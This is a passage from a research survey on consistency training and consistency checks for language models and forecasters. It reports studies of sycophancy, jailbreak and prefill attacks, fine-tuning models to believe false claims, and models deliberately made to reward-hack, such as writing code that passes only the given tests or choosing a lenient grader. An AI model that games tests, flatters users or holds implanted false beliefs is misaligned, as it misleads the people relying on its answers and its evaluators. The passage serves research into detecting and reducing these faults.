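Another way to make a model ignore a cue is to train its internal activity instead of its words. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) introduced activation consistency training. This method records the model's internal state at every layer as it reads a question without the cue, then trains the model to reproduce that state when the cue is added. The loss is the squared difference between the two states, averaged over the text after the cue, which is the same in both prompts.

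Activation training worked about as well as bias-augmented training on user suggestions. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, avoided the user's wrong suggestion 67.8% of the time before training, 80.1% after activation training and 79.5% after bias-augmented training. The test used new questions but the same kind of cue as in training. Irpan and his co-authors also trained models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get the model to comply. Bias-augmented training cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, and activation training cut it to 52.2%. The reported results combine jailbreaks seen in training with new ones, so they don't show how much of the improvement was transfer to new jailbreaks.

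Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, added two methods that match other parts of a model's internal activity. One of them, attention consistency training, matches how much weight the model gives to each earlier word. They also repeated the comparison on Gemma 3 27B and got a very different result. Bias-augmented training lowered the biased reasoning rate on MMLU only from 0.45 to 0.41, while activation training lowered it to about zero. The two groups used different training settings, so the ranking of the methods in one study may not hold in another.

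Gupta and colleagues trained two models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with bias-augmented, activation, attention and rate-matching training on the same prompts. All four methods made the models follow the trained cue, a suggested answer, less often. The effect was weaker on five cues held out of training. Rate-matching transferred best on both models, though on Gemma most of its advantage came from the preference for answer D described earlier. On Llama, it still transferred best after adjusting for answer letters. Bias-augmented training hardly changed how often Llama followed the held-out cues, whereas it had reduced this by 37% in GPT-3.5.

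The trained cue could also regain its influence when it moved to a different place in the prompt. Gupta and his co-authors placed every training cue before the question. When they put the same cues at the end of the prompt, activation and attention training reduced the tendency to follow wrong ones by less than a tenth. Llama followed them more often after bias-augmented training than before any training. Position mattered more than wording in this experiment, since new wordings lost about as much influence as familiar ones if the cue stayed ahead of the answer options.

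Bias-augmented training may have done better in the original study partly because the training cues appeared in several positions. A reserved cue can differ from the trained one in both kind and position. If an evaluator trains a model only on cues at the beginning of the prompt, then tests it on a new kind of cue at the end, a poor result may be due to the position alone.

### New subjects and new kinds of pressure

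Training on an invariance relation seems to carry over more readily to new subject matter than to new cues. *Flip-Flop Consistency* trained a model on one dataset at a time to give the same answer to differently formatted prompts, then tested it on other datasets. Agreement between formats rose in 64 of 80 pairs of datasets, by 7.5 percentage points on average. That is about half the average gain of 15.2 points when each of the eight training datasets was also the test dataset. The paper did not train on three other datasets where the method had worked poorly, so the averages may be somewhat inflated.

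Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, studied a relation in which the irrelevant feature is the language of the question. They trained a model on 390 questions about high-school microeconomics to rank the answers similarly in different languages. Its consistency score on other subjects, such as anatomy and college mathematics, rose by about 11 points out of 100. The same model gained 12.6 points in their main experiment, which covered the whole benchmark. Neither this test nor the one across datasets had a control trained on the same questions without the consistency signal, so some of the gains may come from further training in general.

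A model can also learn a broader rule than the training examples require. Gautam and his co-authors studied prompts containing facts about a historical or fictional figure, which can lead a model to answer as that figure. With 32 such facts, the original model took on the identity of harmful figures 93% of the time. After bias-augmented training with facts about Hitler only, the model stopped adopting any of the 44 identities tested. Training on facts about Gandhi had the same effect. The model had apparently learned not to adopt any identity, harmful or harmless, from background facts.

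The researchers then tested transfer between more distant problems, again on Gemma 3 27B. Each row of the table shows a model with different training. The sycophancy column gives the share of the original biased reasoning rate that remained after training. The prefill attack column gives the increase in harmful compliance when an attacker writes the first words of the model's response. The frustration score, from 0 to 10, measures signs of distress when a user keeps rejecting the model's answers. Lower is better in every column.

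| Trained on | Sycophancy | Jailbreak success | Prefill attacks | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 4.50 |
| Sycophancy | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 5.91 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| Frustration | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

(The paper's own table gives 0.04 in place of 0.15, but its detailed results show a fall from 0.267 to 0.039, which leaves about 0.15.)

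Training on jailbreaks reduced sycophancy by more than half, which Gautam and his co-authors present as positive transfer. But jailbreaks succeeded slightly more often after the training, so the transfer ratio would divide a large gain by a small loss. The model had not learned to resist jailbreaks, at least as this test measured it, so it is hard to attribute the drop in sycophancy to such learning. A control with the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning would help to show whether any similar training would have had the same effect.

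Training against frustration raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 49% to 87%. The researchers suggest that the model learned to stay calm and keep helping under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request. In both problems the prompt puts pressure on the model, but they call for opposite behaviour.

Even within sycophancy, training can improve results a lot on one test and only a little on another. Attention training cut biased reasoning on a held-out multiple-choice test to 2% of its original level, averaged over five models. On Anthropic's sycophancy questions, where 50% would mean no sycophancy, the same models' average score fell only from 90% to 84%.

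### Why might cues transfer better than logical relations?

In GPT-3.5, training on one cue reduced bias more than the control did on seven of the eight held-out cues. By contrast, correcting forecasts for negation made them less consistent on several other logical relations. No experiment explains this difference, so the explanations that follow are conjecture.

Training may teach a single habit that works for many cues. A model that gives less weight to remarks around a question will resist a suggested answer, irrelevant trivia and a wrong example, even if it has not learned what they have in common. Each logical relation, however, requires its own calculation. Knowing that the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to one does not tell a forecaster how likely two events are to happen together. This account fits the lack of transfer to Positional Bias, which has no remark to ignore,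 and to paraphrased questions, where the original study also found no benefit. It does not explain why Post Hoc and Wrong Few-Shot differed so much.

The training target may also be easier to reach when a model learns to ignore a cue than when it learns to make its forecasts consistent. The model has already shown that it can answer the question without the cue, so it only has to keep the cue from changing its answer. When two forecasts contradict each other, neither is obviously the one to train toward, and making them agree may require knowledge the model lacks.

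Evidence from inside the models gives some support for a common cause. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) traces the influence of six kinds of cue in multiple-choice questions to attention heads, small components that move information from one part of the text to another. The heads were already present after the model's initial training on text. The paper suggests that a single intervention on them could reduce several biases. If different cues affect the answer through the same heads, training that weakens this effect for one cue should weaken it for the others.

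However, the consistency training methods do not seem to remove that route. Gupta and his co-authors looked at the errors that the cue still caused in the trained models, and reset these heads to their activity without the cue. This corrected between 60% and 91% of the errors, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Consistency training had made the cue less effective, but when it still caused an error, its influence usually passed through the same heads as before. This may be one reason a cue in a new position could regain its influence.

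If the evaluator wants a model that can tell useful remarks from useless ones, a habit of discounting remarks would also be a shared shortcut. Gupta and his co-authors tested this by taking questions that the models got wrong without a cue and adding a cue that pointed either to the right answer or to a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of cue more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less often, and the correct cues lost about as much influence as the wrong ones. An evaluation with only wrong cues would have given the same high score to a model that ignores every cue and to one that judges each on its merits.

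The comparison with logical relations is also uneven. The clearest negative results for logical relations come from ArbitrageForecaster, which involved no training. Nobody has yet trained a forecaster on one law of probability and measured the others against a matched control, as Chua and his co-authors did with cues. The apparent difference in transfer may therefore be partly due to which experiments researchers have run.

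## If coherence spreads to untrained relations, is the model right?

If a forecaster trained on some relations also satisfies held-out relations that no known shortcut satisfies, that is good evidence that its answers are consistent with one another. But the answers may all be wrong, because a model can derive every one of them from the same false picture of the world.

### A coherent forecaster with a false picture

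A forecaster that is coherent on the tested relations can still be incoherent on others. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, use the same standard of general coherence as de Finetti's theorem, which requires that a single probability distribution produce all the forecasts. Forecasts can meet this standard and still be wrong, because the distribution does not have to match reality.

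Suppose a forecaster wrongly believes that a government is about to collapse. Let A be the prime minister's resignation and B an early election.

| Outcome | Probability in the forecaster's picture |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.85 |
| A only | 0.05 |
| B only | 0.05 |
| Neither | 0.05 |

The forecaster takes all its answers from this table. It gives 90% to A, 90% to B, 95% to "A or B", about 94% to B given A, and 50% to B given not A. These answers satisfy all ten relations that Paleka and colleagues defined and would satisfy any other law of probability.

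If neither A nor B happens, the forecaster's Brier score is 0.9² = 0.81 on each. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, although it fails three of the ten relations. A forecaster that gave A 20% and "not A" 70% would have failed the negation check, with a violation score of about 0.013, but its squared errors would have been 0.04 and 0.09.

Predd and colleagues prove that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set has a lower total error whatever happens. For example, replacing the pair (0.2, 0.7) with (0.25, 0.75) lowers the total error from 0.13 to 0.125 if A does not happen and from 1.13 to 1.125 if it does. One of the two forecasts may get worse, but the total always improves. No coherent set can be improved on in this way, so only the outcomes can show which of two coherent forecasters is better. Making the pair coherent lowers its total error by 0.005, while the forecaster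 with the false picture has a total error of 1.62 on the same two questions.

Testing on reserved relations can therefore expose a model that has learned only a narrow shortcut, but it cannot distinguish a coherent model that is right from one that is wrong. Suppose that after training, 40% of models use a shortcut, 30% are coherent but wrong, and 30% are coherent and right. If all the coherent models and 5% of the shortcut models pass a reserved relation, a pass raises the probability that a model is right from 30% to 48%. Testing on more relations could eliminate the remaining shortcut models, but the probability would rise only to 50%.

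### False beliefs that spread

Language models can acquire errors of this kind. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that treated a false claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They then gave the model tasks in which the claim mattered only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating how much bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment.

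Across 24 false claims, the trained models usually gave answers consistent with the claim, unless it was wildly implausible. They mostly kept to the claim when the researchers told them they had been fine-tuned on something false, and when another model pointed out contradictions over several turns. In a separate test on a reasoning model, longer reasoning made little difference.

Implausible claims were easier to expose. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. A check comparing the two answers would have caught the contradiction. An invented but believable news event conflicts with much less of what a model has learned, so it creates fewer contradictions. Slocum and colleagues tested whether beliefs carried over between tasks. They did not test whether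 the models' probabilities obeyed the laws of probability, so the models may not have been coherent in the strict sense.

### Features that satisfy the constraint without being true

A more optimistic view is that few things inside a model other than its knowledge of the truth would satisfy consistency constraints. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search, trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe sees each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and outputs a probability that each version is true. Call these p₊ and p₋. Training minimizes

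[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is the negation relation. The second penalizes the most obvious shortcut, answering 50% to everything. The method uses no correct answers.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that features unrelated to truth can also minimize this loss. For any rule h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, a probe can output p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h. The first term is then [h − h]² = 0, and the second is zero because either h or 1 − h is zero. A second theorem shows that, under a symmetrical version of the loss, swapping any probe's verdicts on any chosen questions leaves the loss unchanged.

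The theorems show that such probes can exist, but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews. The probes were meant to detect whether a review was positive, but their accuracy on this fell to chance, and many detected the added word perfectly. In another experiment, the prompt described a character called Alice who dislikes capitalism and misclassifies texts about companies. Almost half of the probes reproduced Alice's misclassifications of these texts while classifying other topics well.

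Adding relations other than negation would rule out many arbitrary features. For example, the letter-counting rule would soon violate the relations for "A and B" and "A or B". But the answers that are true in any logically possible world satisfy every relation. For twenty logically independent events, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, coherent sets of yes-or-no answers, and only one is correct.

How much this matters in practice depends on how many of these sets a model represents. Burns has suggested there may be few enough for researchers to list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and his co-authors expect many, because predicting internet text requires a model to represent what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Such beliefs may be largely coherent, so checking additional relations would not exclude them. This part of their argument is conjecture.

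Newer methods have the same weakness when truth is not the most prominent feature. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced a method that searches for logically consistent labels that the model can predict from one another. The paper tested the method's limits on pairs of poems in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, without telling the model this rule. The method's labels were no better than random guesses.

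In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods on political statements. When the prompt asked whether the statements were factually correct, all but one family of methods produced labels that matched political leaning better than truth. These approaches can work well on ordinary benchmarks. Canavan and colleagues note that, with small training sets, fine-tuning on labels from the 2025 method matched fine-tuning on correct labels. Coherence can help recover the truth when truth is what the model represents most prominently, but a coherence score cannot show that it is.

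### When training rewards agreement

Training for agreement tends to strengthen whatever answer a model already prefers. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analysed a method that samples many answers to a question and rewards those that match the majority. A penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its current version. If p is the current probability of the majority answer, the best possible update gives

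p_new / (1 − p_new) = e^(1/β) × p / (1 − p).

The odds of the majority answer rise by the same factor whether it is right or wrong. Real training moves only part of the way at each step. But if the majority answer stays the same and each step makes it more likely, its probability approaches 1.

He and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems in this way. At first it improved about as much as a model trained on correct answers. Later the agreement reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and even with the most stable settings they found, performance collapsed after about 1,000 steps. In another experiment, they trained a separate copy of the model on each of 25 problems, rewarding confidence. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its original answer.

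Training on wrong answers could improve answers to other questions. The researchers chose six problems on which the most rewarded answer was usually wrong, and trained the model on each separately. Its answers to two problems outside the training data went from wrong to right. An improvement on untrained questions therefore does not show that the training reinforced correct answers.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) explains how a bias can spread through this kind of training. Every problem contributes to the update of a parameter that shifts all answers in the same direction, for example towards a preferred value, whereas a parameter that affects only one problem is updated by that problem alone. Training therefore favours general biases, which can make answers agree without making them correct.

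### Consistency training on models with known faults

Africa and Mani's experiment with 108 deliberately misbehaving models shows how large these effects can be. The main results cover 602 training runs. In five of the seven methods, each model labelled new prompts and then trained on its own labels. The other two methods were activation training and bias-augmented training.

Africa and Mani measured each fault with its own test:

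- **Reward hacking:** 24 tasks that the model could exploit, for instance by choosing a lenient grader or writing code that works only for the given test cases.
- **Emergent misalignment:** 56 open-ended questions, with GPT-4o rating how well the answers fitted human values.
- **Spurious correlations:** restaurant reviews in which a mention of the ambiance, linked to positive reviews in training, pointed to the wrong rating.
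- **Sycophancy:** how often the model confirmed a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors.

The table shows the average change in each fault in percentage points, so a negative number is an improvement. The first row gives each fault's average rate before consistency training. The last row is the control, which was trained on the model's most likely answer to each prompt.

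| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlations | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate before training | 76.1% | 18.0% | 40.3% | 77.6% |
| Pick the most confident of three answers | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Rank answers from different sampling methods | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Keep answers that agree across formats | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Revise a first draft | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
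| Attach the model's own score to its answer | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| Activation training | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
| Bias-augmented training | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| Control | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |

Reward hacking fell on average under every method, and emergent misalignment fell under most, but sycophancy rose under six of the seven. Spurious correlations changed by less than four points under the first five methods, and the last two moved them in opposite directions. Results varied widely between runs. After correction for multiple comparisons, the direction of change was statistically reliable for only six of the 28 combinations of method and fault.

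The two methods with the largest effects may have damaged the models. In one of the paper's tables, models trained with these methods score 28% and 26% on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, compared with about 52% for the other methods. Random guessing would score 25%. A breakdown by model gives conflicting figures, so the extent of any damage is unclear. If it was severe, some of the fall in reward hacking may reflect lost ability.

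### Selection and self-training

Africa and Mani's result about drawing k independent answers from a model and keeping the highest-scoring one has a short proof. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s is misbehaviour. The selected answer then misbehaves with probability E[η(S_max)], where S_max is the highest of the k scores and E is the average over random draws. Drawing more answers can raise S_max but never lower it. If η never falls as the score rises, increasing k from 1, a single random answer, therefore never makes misbehaviour less likely. If η never rises with the score, increasing k never makes misbehaviour more likely.

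Suppose half of a model's forecasts score high for consistency and half score low, and that 40% of the high-scoring forecasts and 20% of the low-scoring ones are wrong. A forecast chosen at random is wrong 30% of the time. Choosing the higher-scoring of two raises the error rate to 35%, and choosing the highest-scoring of four raises it to about 39%. If wrong forecasts tend to be more coherent than right ones, selecting harder for coherence makes errors more common.

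However, selection does not seem to explain most of the results. The misbehaviour rate usually differed by less than ten points between low-scoring and high-scoring answers, too little to account for the larger changes. In one test, the method that attaches the model's own score reduced reward hacking by 22% when it generated one answer per prompt, but did not reduce it when it chose among eight.

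Africa and Mani conclude that much of the effect comes from training the model on text it generated itself that differs in style and content from its usual output. The control supports this for reward hacking, where only two methods, ranking and bias-augmented training, did significantly better than the control. Selection may still contribute to sycophancy, which rose under most methods but hardly changed in the control. The evidence for this is weaker, because only one method differed significantly from the control in a paired comparison, and the control's answers were also sampled differently.

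They report that the labels from a small and a large model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy, where the answers followed a fixed template of praise and agreement. This supports their view that consistency training entrenches only stable faults, but a comparison between two models is only indirect evidence that a fault is stable within one model. Stability may also depend on the model. At 70 billion parameters, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23 points on average, though each setting was run only once. Across the five methods that generate labels, sycophancy rose by about 20 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but hardly changed in the developer's instruction-tuned version.

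A sycophantic model can agree with users across many topics and wordings, so consistent behaviour does not show that a model is right. Africa and Mani detected the fault because they knew the correct answers to the arithmetic problems.

### What outside evidence adds

A little outside evidence can settle questions that further consistency checks cannot. For example, the loss in contrast-consistent search treats "true" and "false" symmetrically, so even a probe that perfectly separates true statements from false ones does not show which group is which. Burns and his co-authors resolved this by comparing the probe's classifications with known answers.

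Forecasts can be tested against events that have since resolved. Suppose events that a model rates at 90% happen 90% of the time if its picture of the world is right, and 50% of the time if it is wrong. Each event that happens favours the right picture by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each that doesn't happen favours the wrong one by 0.5/0.1 = 5. If nine out of ten events happen, the combined likelihood ratio is 1.8⁹/5, or about 40 in favour of the right picture. If models with right and wrong pictures would both pass the coherence checks, passing them leaves the ratio at 1, however many checks there are.

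This calculation assumes that the events are independent. Ten questions that all depend on whether one government falls provide little more evidence than a single question. The evaluator should therefore choose questions that test different parts of the model's beliefs. If those beliefs are coherent, each outcome can be more useful, because it can also be evidence for or against other forecasts that rest on the same assumptions.

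When nobody can label the difficult questions, an evaluator can label easier ones, but a model may treat the two differently. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on simple comparisons of numbers, then used it to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Combining labelled easy questions with consistency constraints on the hard ones helped in some tests, but not reliably. An evaluator without labels for the hard questions could miss such a failure.

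For mathematics and programming, the outside evidence can come from a proof checker or running the code. As He and colleagues point out, these checks do not rely on the model's own confidence, so they do not become less reliable as the model improves. A proof checker such as Lean can establish that a proof is valid for the statement as written, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original question.

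## Can checks be generated afresh so that there is no fixed target?

A published set of check items gives developers a fixed target to train on, which an evaluator can remove by generating new items for each evaluation. This is easier for consistency checks than for ordinary exams, because nobody has to supply the right answers. But the new items may still test the same relation between answers as the old ones, and a model that has learned that relation, or a shortcut that satisfies it, will pass them.

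### How an automatic generator works

Paleka and colleagues built a generator for forecasting that works in six steps:

1. Collect base questions from forecasting platforms or news articles, or have a language model write them.
2. For relations that involve several events, have a language model rate from 0 to 10 how much sense it makes to combine particular questions, and keep the top 200 of 2,000 combinations for each relation.
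3. Have a language model write the other questions that the relation needs, such as "A and B" or "A given B", with full criteria for how they resolve.
4. Use a second call to a language model to reject items whose questions do not have the intended logical form.
5. Put each question to the forecaster separately.
6. Compute the violation score for each item and apply the 0.01 threshold.

The rating in step 2 keeps out questions that nobody would ask. In the prompt's examples, Donald Trump winning the 2024 election is worth combining with US growth exceeding 3.5% in 2025, since one might affect the other, but not with a new deadlift record.

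Step 3 is difficult because the compound question has to contain every relevant detail of the original questions, which the forecaster doesn't see. Paleka and colleagues say that only the newest models at the time could properly write the criteria for such questions.

The verification prompt in step 4 gives an example of an item that can look sound but should be rejected: if at least half of the world's population lives in Asia in 2050, then Asia will have at least 3 billion residents. Whether this follows depends on the size of the world's population that year.

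For their long-horizon set, the researchers had GPT-4o write 900 questions about events up to 2028, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union. From these they generated 300 items for each of the ten relations. They then tested GPT-4o on the items, having it write out its reasoning, and it failed 7% of the Consequence items and 66% of the Cond items. They could measure these failures years before the questions resolve.

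The set is public, so newer models may have trained on it. Paleka and colleagues point out that it contains no answers to memorize, so a leak does not automatically spoil the scores as it can with an ordinary benchmark. A developer could still train a model to give consistent answers to these 3,000 items, and the researchers suggest that a future version include a secret subset.

The generator can also start from a single question. A language model writes related questions about prerequisites, consequences and alternative outcomes, and the program builds check items from them. An evaluator could use this method to produce new checks on any subject users ask about.

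### Four policies for keeping checks fresh

An evaluator with a generator still has to decide what to renew. The policies in this table can be combined.

| Policy | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New items for a known relation | Memorizing items | Learning the relation itself, or the generator's usual phrasing |
| Relations drawn at random for each question | Fitting one relation at the expense of the others | Shortcuts that satisfy most of the pool |
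| Scheduled rotation from a private pool | Fitting the evaluator's templates in advance | Training on publicly known relations that entail the private ones |
| An adversary that searches for failures | Passing only because difficult items are rare | Failures that the search misses, and faulty items that look like failures |

Yuan and colleagues followed the first policy, training their model on forecasting questions released up to February 2026 and testing it on questions released from May to July. So the 89% fall in negation error cannot come from memorized items. But the training and test items covered the same three relations, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the related questions for both. The result does not show how the model would do on another relation or on items from another generator.

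An older experiment by Fluri and colleagues shows why new items are not enough. They told GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and then answer both. The share of negation items with a gap above 0.2 fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. This improvement came from a general instruction, so it would probably have appeared on new negation items too. But large violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on paraphrases and from 58.8% to 68.6% on Bayes' rule. There was no sign of improvement beyond negation, although each increase amounts to only about five items and may be noise.

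Generated items can also share a recognizable format. In their prompt for the Or relation, Paleka and colleagues recommend the wording "Will either of the following occur: (a) P (b) Q?" where a simpler phrasing might be ambiguous. A model could learn to answer consistently in this format and still be inconsistent when a user asks the same thing in ordinary words. Using several language models and prompts to write the items would make this less likely.

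The second policy, drawing relations at random, comes from a suggestion by Paleka and colleagues for using many checks with little compute, particularly in training. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes seven of the ten relations, so it fails a single random relation 30% of the time. It fails at least one of three different relations 71% of the time, since it passes all three in only 35 of the 120 possible sets. A forecaster that ignores conditions passes eight of the ten, so it fails 20% of the time with one relation and 53% with three, provided the events affect one another's chances.

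The evaluator can improve these odds by favouring relations that are hard to satisfy by accident. Richardson and colleagues measure this in bits, as −log₂ of the share of possible combinations of truth values that satisfy a constraint. "A or B" scores about 0.4 bits, while "A and B" scores 2. However, this measure assumes random answers, and a model may use a shortcut instead. For example, "exactly one of A and B" scores 1 bit, yet a model that always answers 50% satisfies the corresponding relation between probabilities. The evaluator therefore also needs a list of known shortcuts.

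A larger pool does not necessarily contain more variety. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 relations from 44 papers. The most common type requires the answer to stay the same after a harmless change, such as a synonym or a typing error. A model that always gives the same answer would satisfy every relation of this type but fail the next most common type, which requires the answer to change, for example after a negation is inserted. A random draw should include both types.

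Some checks use the model's own output as part of the item. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which a model gives an example of a concept, such as "mammal", and then judges whether that example is valid. A developer cannot collect these items in advance, because they do not exist until the model answers. But the relation being tested is still fixed, and a model can pass by approving everything or by giving only obvious examples.

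If the developer trains on the same pool that the evaluator draws from, the model will eventually train on every relation, so random drawing holds none back for evaluation. Under the third policy, the evaluator keeps a private pool of relations, prompts and generators, uses some of them in each evaluation and then retires them. This stops a developer from fitting the templates beforehand. It hides the relations less well, because the laws of probability are public and, as shown earlier, three of the ten relations entail the other seven.

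The pool of relations also runs out. An evaluator who has twelve and uses three per quarter has to invent new ones after a year. Paleka and colleagues propose two more that could extend their list. One checks whether the answer to which of two events is more likely matches the stated probabilities. The other, adapted from Fluri and colleagues, checks predictions of a quantity that can only move in one direction over time, such as a sports record.

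### Searching for items that a model fails

The first three policies choose items without regard to how the model will do on them, so if failures are rare, most items won't produce one. Fluri and colleagues showed how much a guided search can help when they used a genetic algorithm on the chess engine Leela.

The algorithm starts with 1,000 random positions without pawns and measures how much Leela's evaluation changes when the board is rotated 180 degrees, which should make no difference. It selects positions with large changes, swaps pieces between pairs of them, makes small random alterations and repeats this for up to 20 generations. It then starts again with new positions, until it has examined 50,000. It needs only Leela's evaluations, not access to the engine's internal workings. The table shows how many positions had a change above each threshold, on Leela's scale from −1 to 1.

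| Change in evaluation | Random sampling | Search, run 1 | Search, run 2 | Search, run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.9% | 8.8% | 8.5% |
| Above 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| Above 0.25 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Above 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Above 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.2% | 0.08% |
| Above 1.0 | 0% | 0% | <0.01% | 0% |

The ninefold increase the paper reports is for changes above 0.75 in the first run, or roughly 45 positions compared with 5. The second run found about 100. The search found more large discrepancies than random sampling did, but fewer small ones. Its results also cannot be used to estimate how often Leela errs in ordinary use, because the algorithm deliberately looks for unusual positions.

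Knowledge of a model's internal workings can also guide the search. Fluri and colleagues trained a small language model to judge whether legal cases involved a human rights violation. When they paraphrased a randomly chosen fact in a case, the verdict changed only if the model had been close to undecided. Paraphrasing the fact the model attended to most reversed half of the "no violation" verdicts and 7% of the opposite verdicts.

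Guided search should become more important as models improve. When Leela examined eight times as many moves before evaluating a position, its failures on the recommended-move check described earlier fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, so an evaluator would need several times as many random positions to find the same number of failures.

Paleka and colleagues propose a similar adversary for training forecasters. It would write check items that the forecaster is likely to fail, so that passing the easy ones would not be enough. They did not test the idea. Their violation score could guide the search, as the change in evaluation does in chess, but forecasts take more computation than chess evaluations. A search through 50,000 negation items would need 100,000 forecasts.

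Some tests described as adversarial do not adapt to the model. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) tests nine models by asking a question and then challenging their answers with up to eight follow-ups, including misleading claims, emotional appeals and appeals to experts. The follow-ups use the same templates for every model, so a developer could train on the eight types. An adversary that chose each new item based on the model's earlier failures would be harder to prepare for.

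If a search finds no failures, the evaluator learns only that this method found none with this budget. The items it tried are not a random sample, so the result does not give an upper bound on the violation rate.

### What 300 clean items establish

Random sampling finds fewer large failures, but it does allow the evaluator to put a limit on the violation rate. If a model fails a share p of a generator's items, the probability that it passes 300 independent items is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when

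p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If a model passes 300 fresh items without a violation, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its violation rate is below about 1%. One violation among the 300 raises that limit to about 1.6%. With no violations in n items, the limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 items. An evaluator would need about 10,000 random positions for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure as rare as Leela's large shifts after a recommended move (0.03%).

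The limit applies only to the relation tested. If the evaluator divides 300 items equally among ten relations, passing all 30 items for one relation shows only that the violation rate for that relation is below 9.5%. The limit also applies only to the source of the questions. Paleka and colleagues' generator keeps the combinations with the highest relevance ratings, so a low violation rate on its items does not limit the rate on the combinations it discards. A forecaster could also be consistent about elections and inconsistent about medicine.

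The items also have to be independent. Paleka and colleagues turned 221 questions from news articles into 4,763 by having a language model change details such as the country or company. For example, a question about India's wheat and rapeseed harvest became one about wheat and sugarcane in Pakistan. Suppose 300 items come from only 30 original questions, and a model that passes one version of a question always passes the others. The evaluator then has the equivalent of 30 items, and the limit is again 9.5%.

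The calculation remains valid for a model trained on the relation, provided the evaluator draws the items at random after training. It describes how often the model fails items from this generator, regardless of why it passes the others. Training can weaken the inference from a low violation rate to accuracy or to consistency on other relations. For some relations, though, theorems about random spot checks support conclusions about the model's answers as a whole.

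Even without such training, many wrong answers pass consistency checks. Cho and colleagues ran about 561,000 tests on GPT-4 and two open models, using 36 of the relations in their catalogue. Judged against the known right answer, the model's answer to the original input was wrong in about 37% of the tests, and nearly three quarters of those tests still showed no violation of the relation.

### When the generated items are wrong

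A faulty item is one for which the relation does not actually hold, so a model can answer every question correctly and still fail. Let e be the share of faulty items, f the rate at which a model fails them, and v its violation rate on sound items. The evaluator then observes a failure rate of

(1 − e)v + ef.

Suppose 2% of generated items are faulty and the model fails 80% of those. If the model violates the relation on 20% of sound items, the measured failure rate is 21.2%, which is only slightly too high. If it violates the relation on only 0.5% of sound items, the measured rate is about 2.1%, and about three quarters of the failures come from faulty items. The same generator can therefore be accurate enough to evaluate a weak model but not a strong one.

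Faulty items also make a perfect score suspicious. With these numbers, a perfectly coherent model would fail 1.6% of all items, so it would have less than a 1% chance of passing 300 in a row. A model that passed them all may have learned to give matching answers whenever questions look related. Training on items from the same generator could teach it to do that.

Errors are more common in complicated items. In the test set of Yuan and colleagues, a second model rejected 1 of 1,581 negations, 25 of 1,587 chains of nested events and 35 of 404 sets of mutually exclusive outcomes. The researchers found no errors in 50 approved items of each kind, so the error rate for each kind could still be as high as about 6%. Combining all 150 items lowers this limit to 2.0%, assuming that the three kinds are equally common. That is still too high for an evaluator to interpret a failure rate of 1%.

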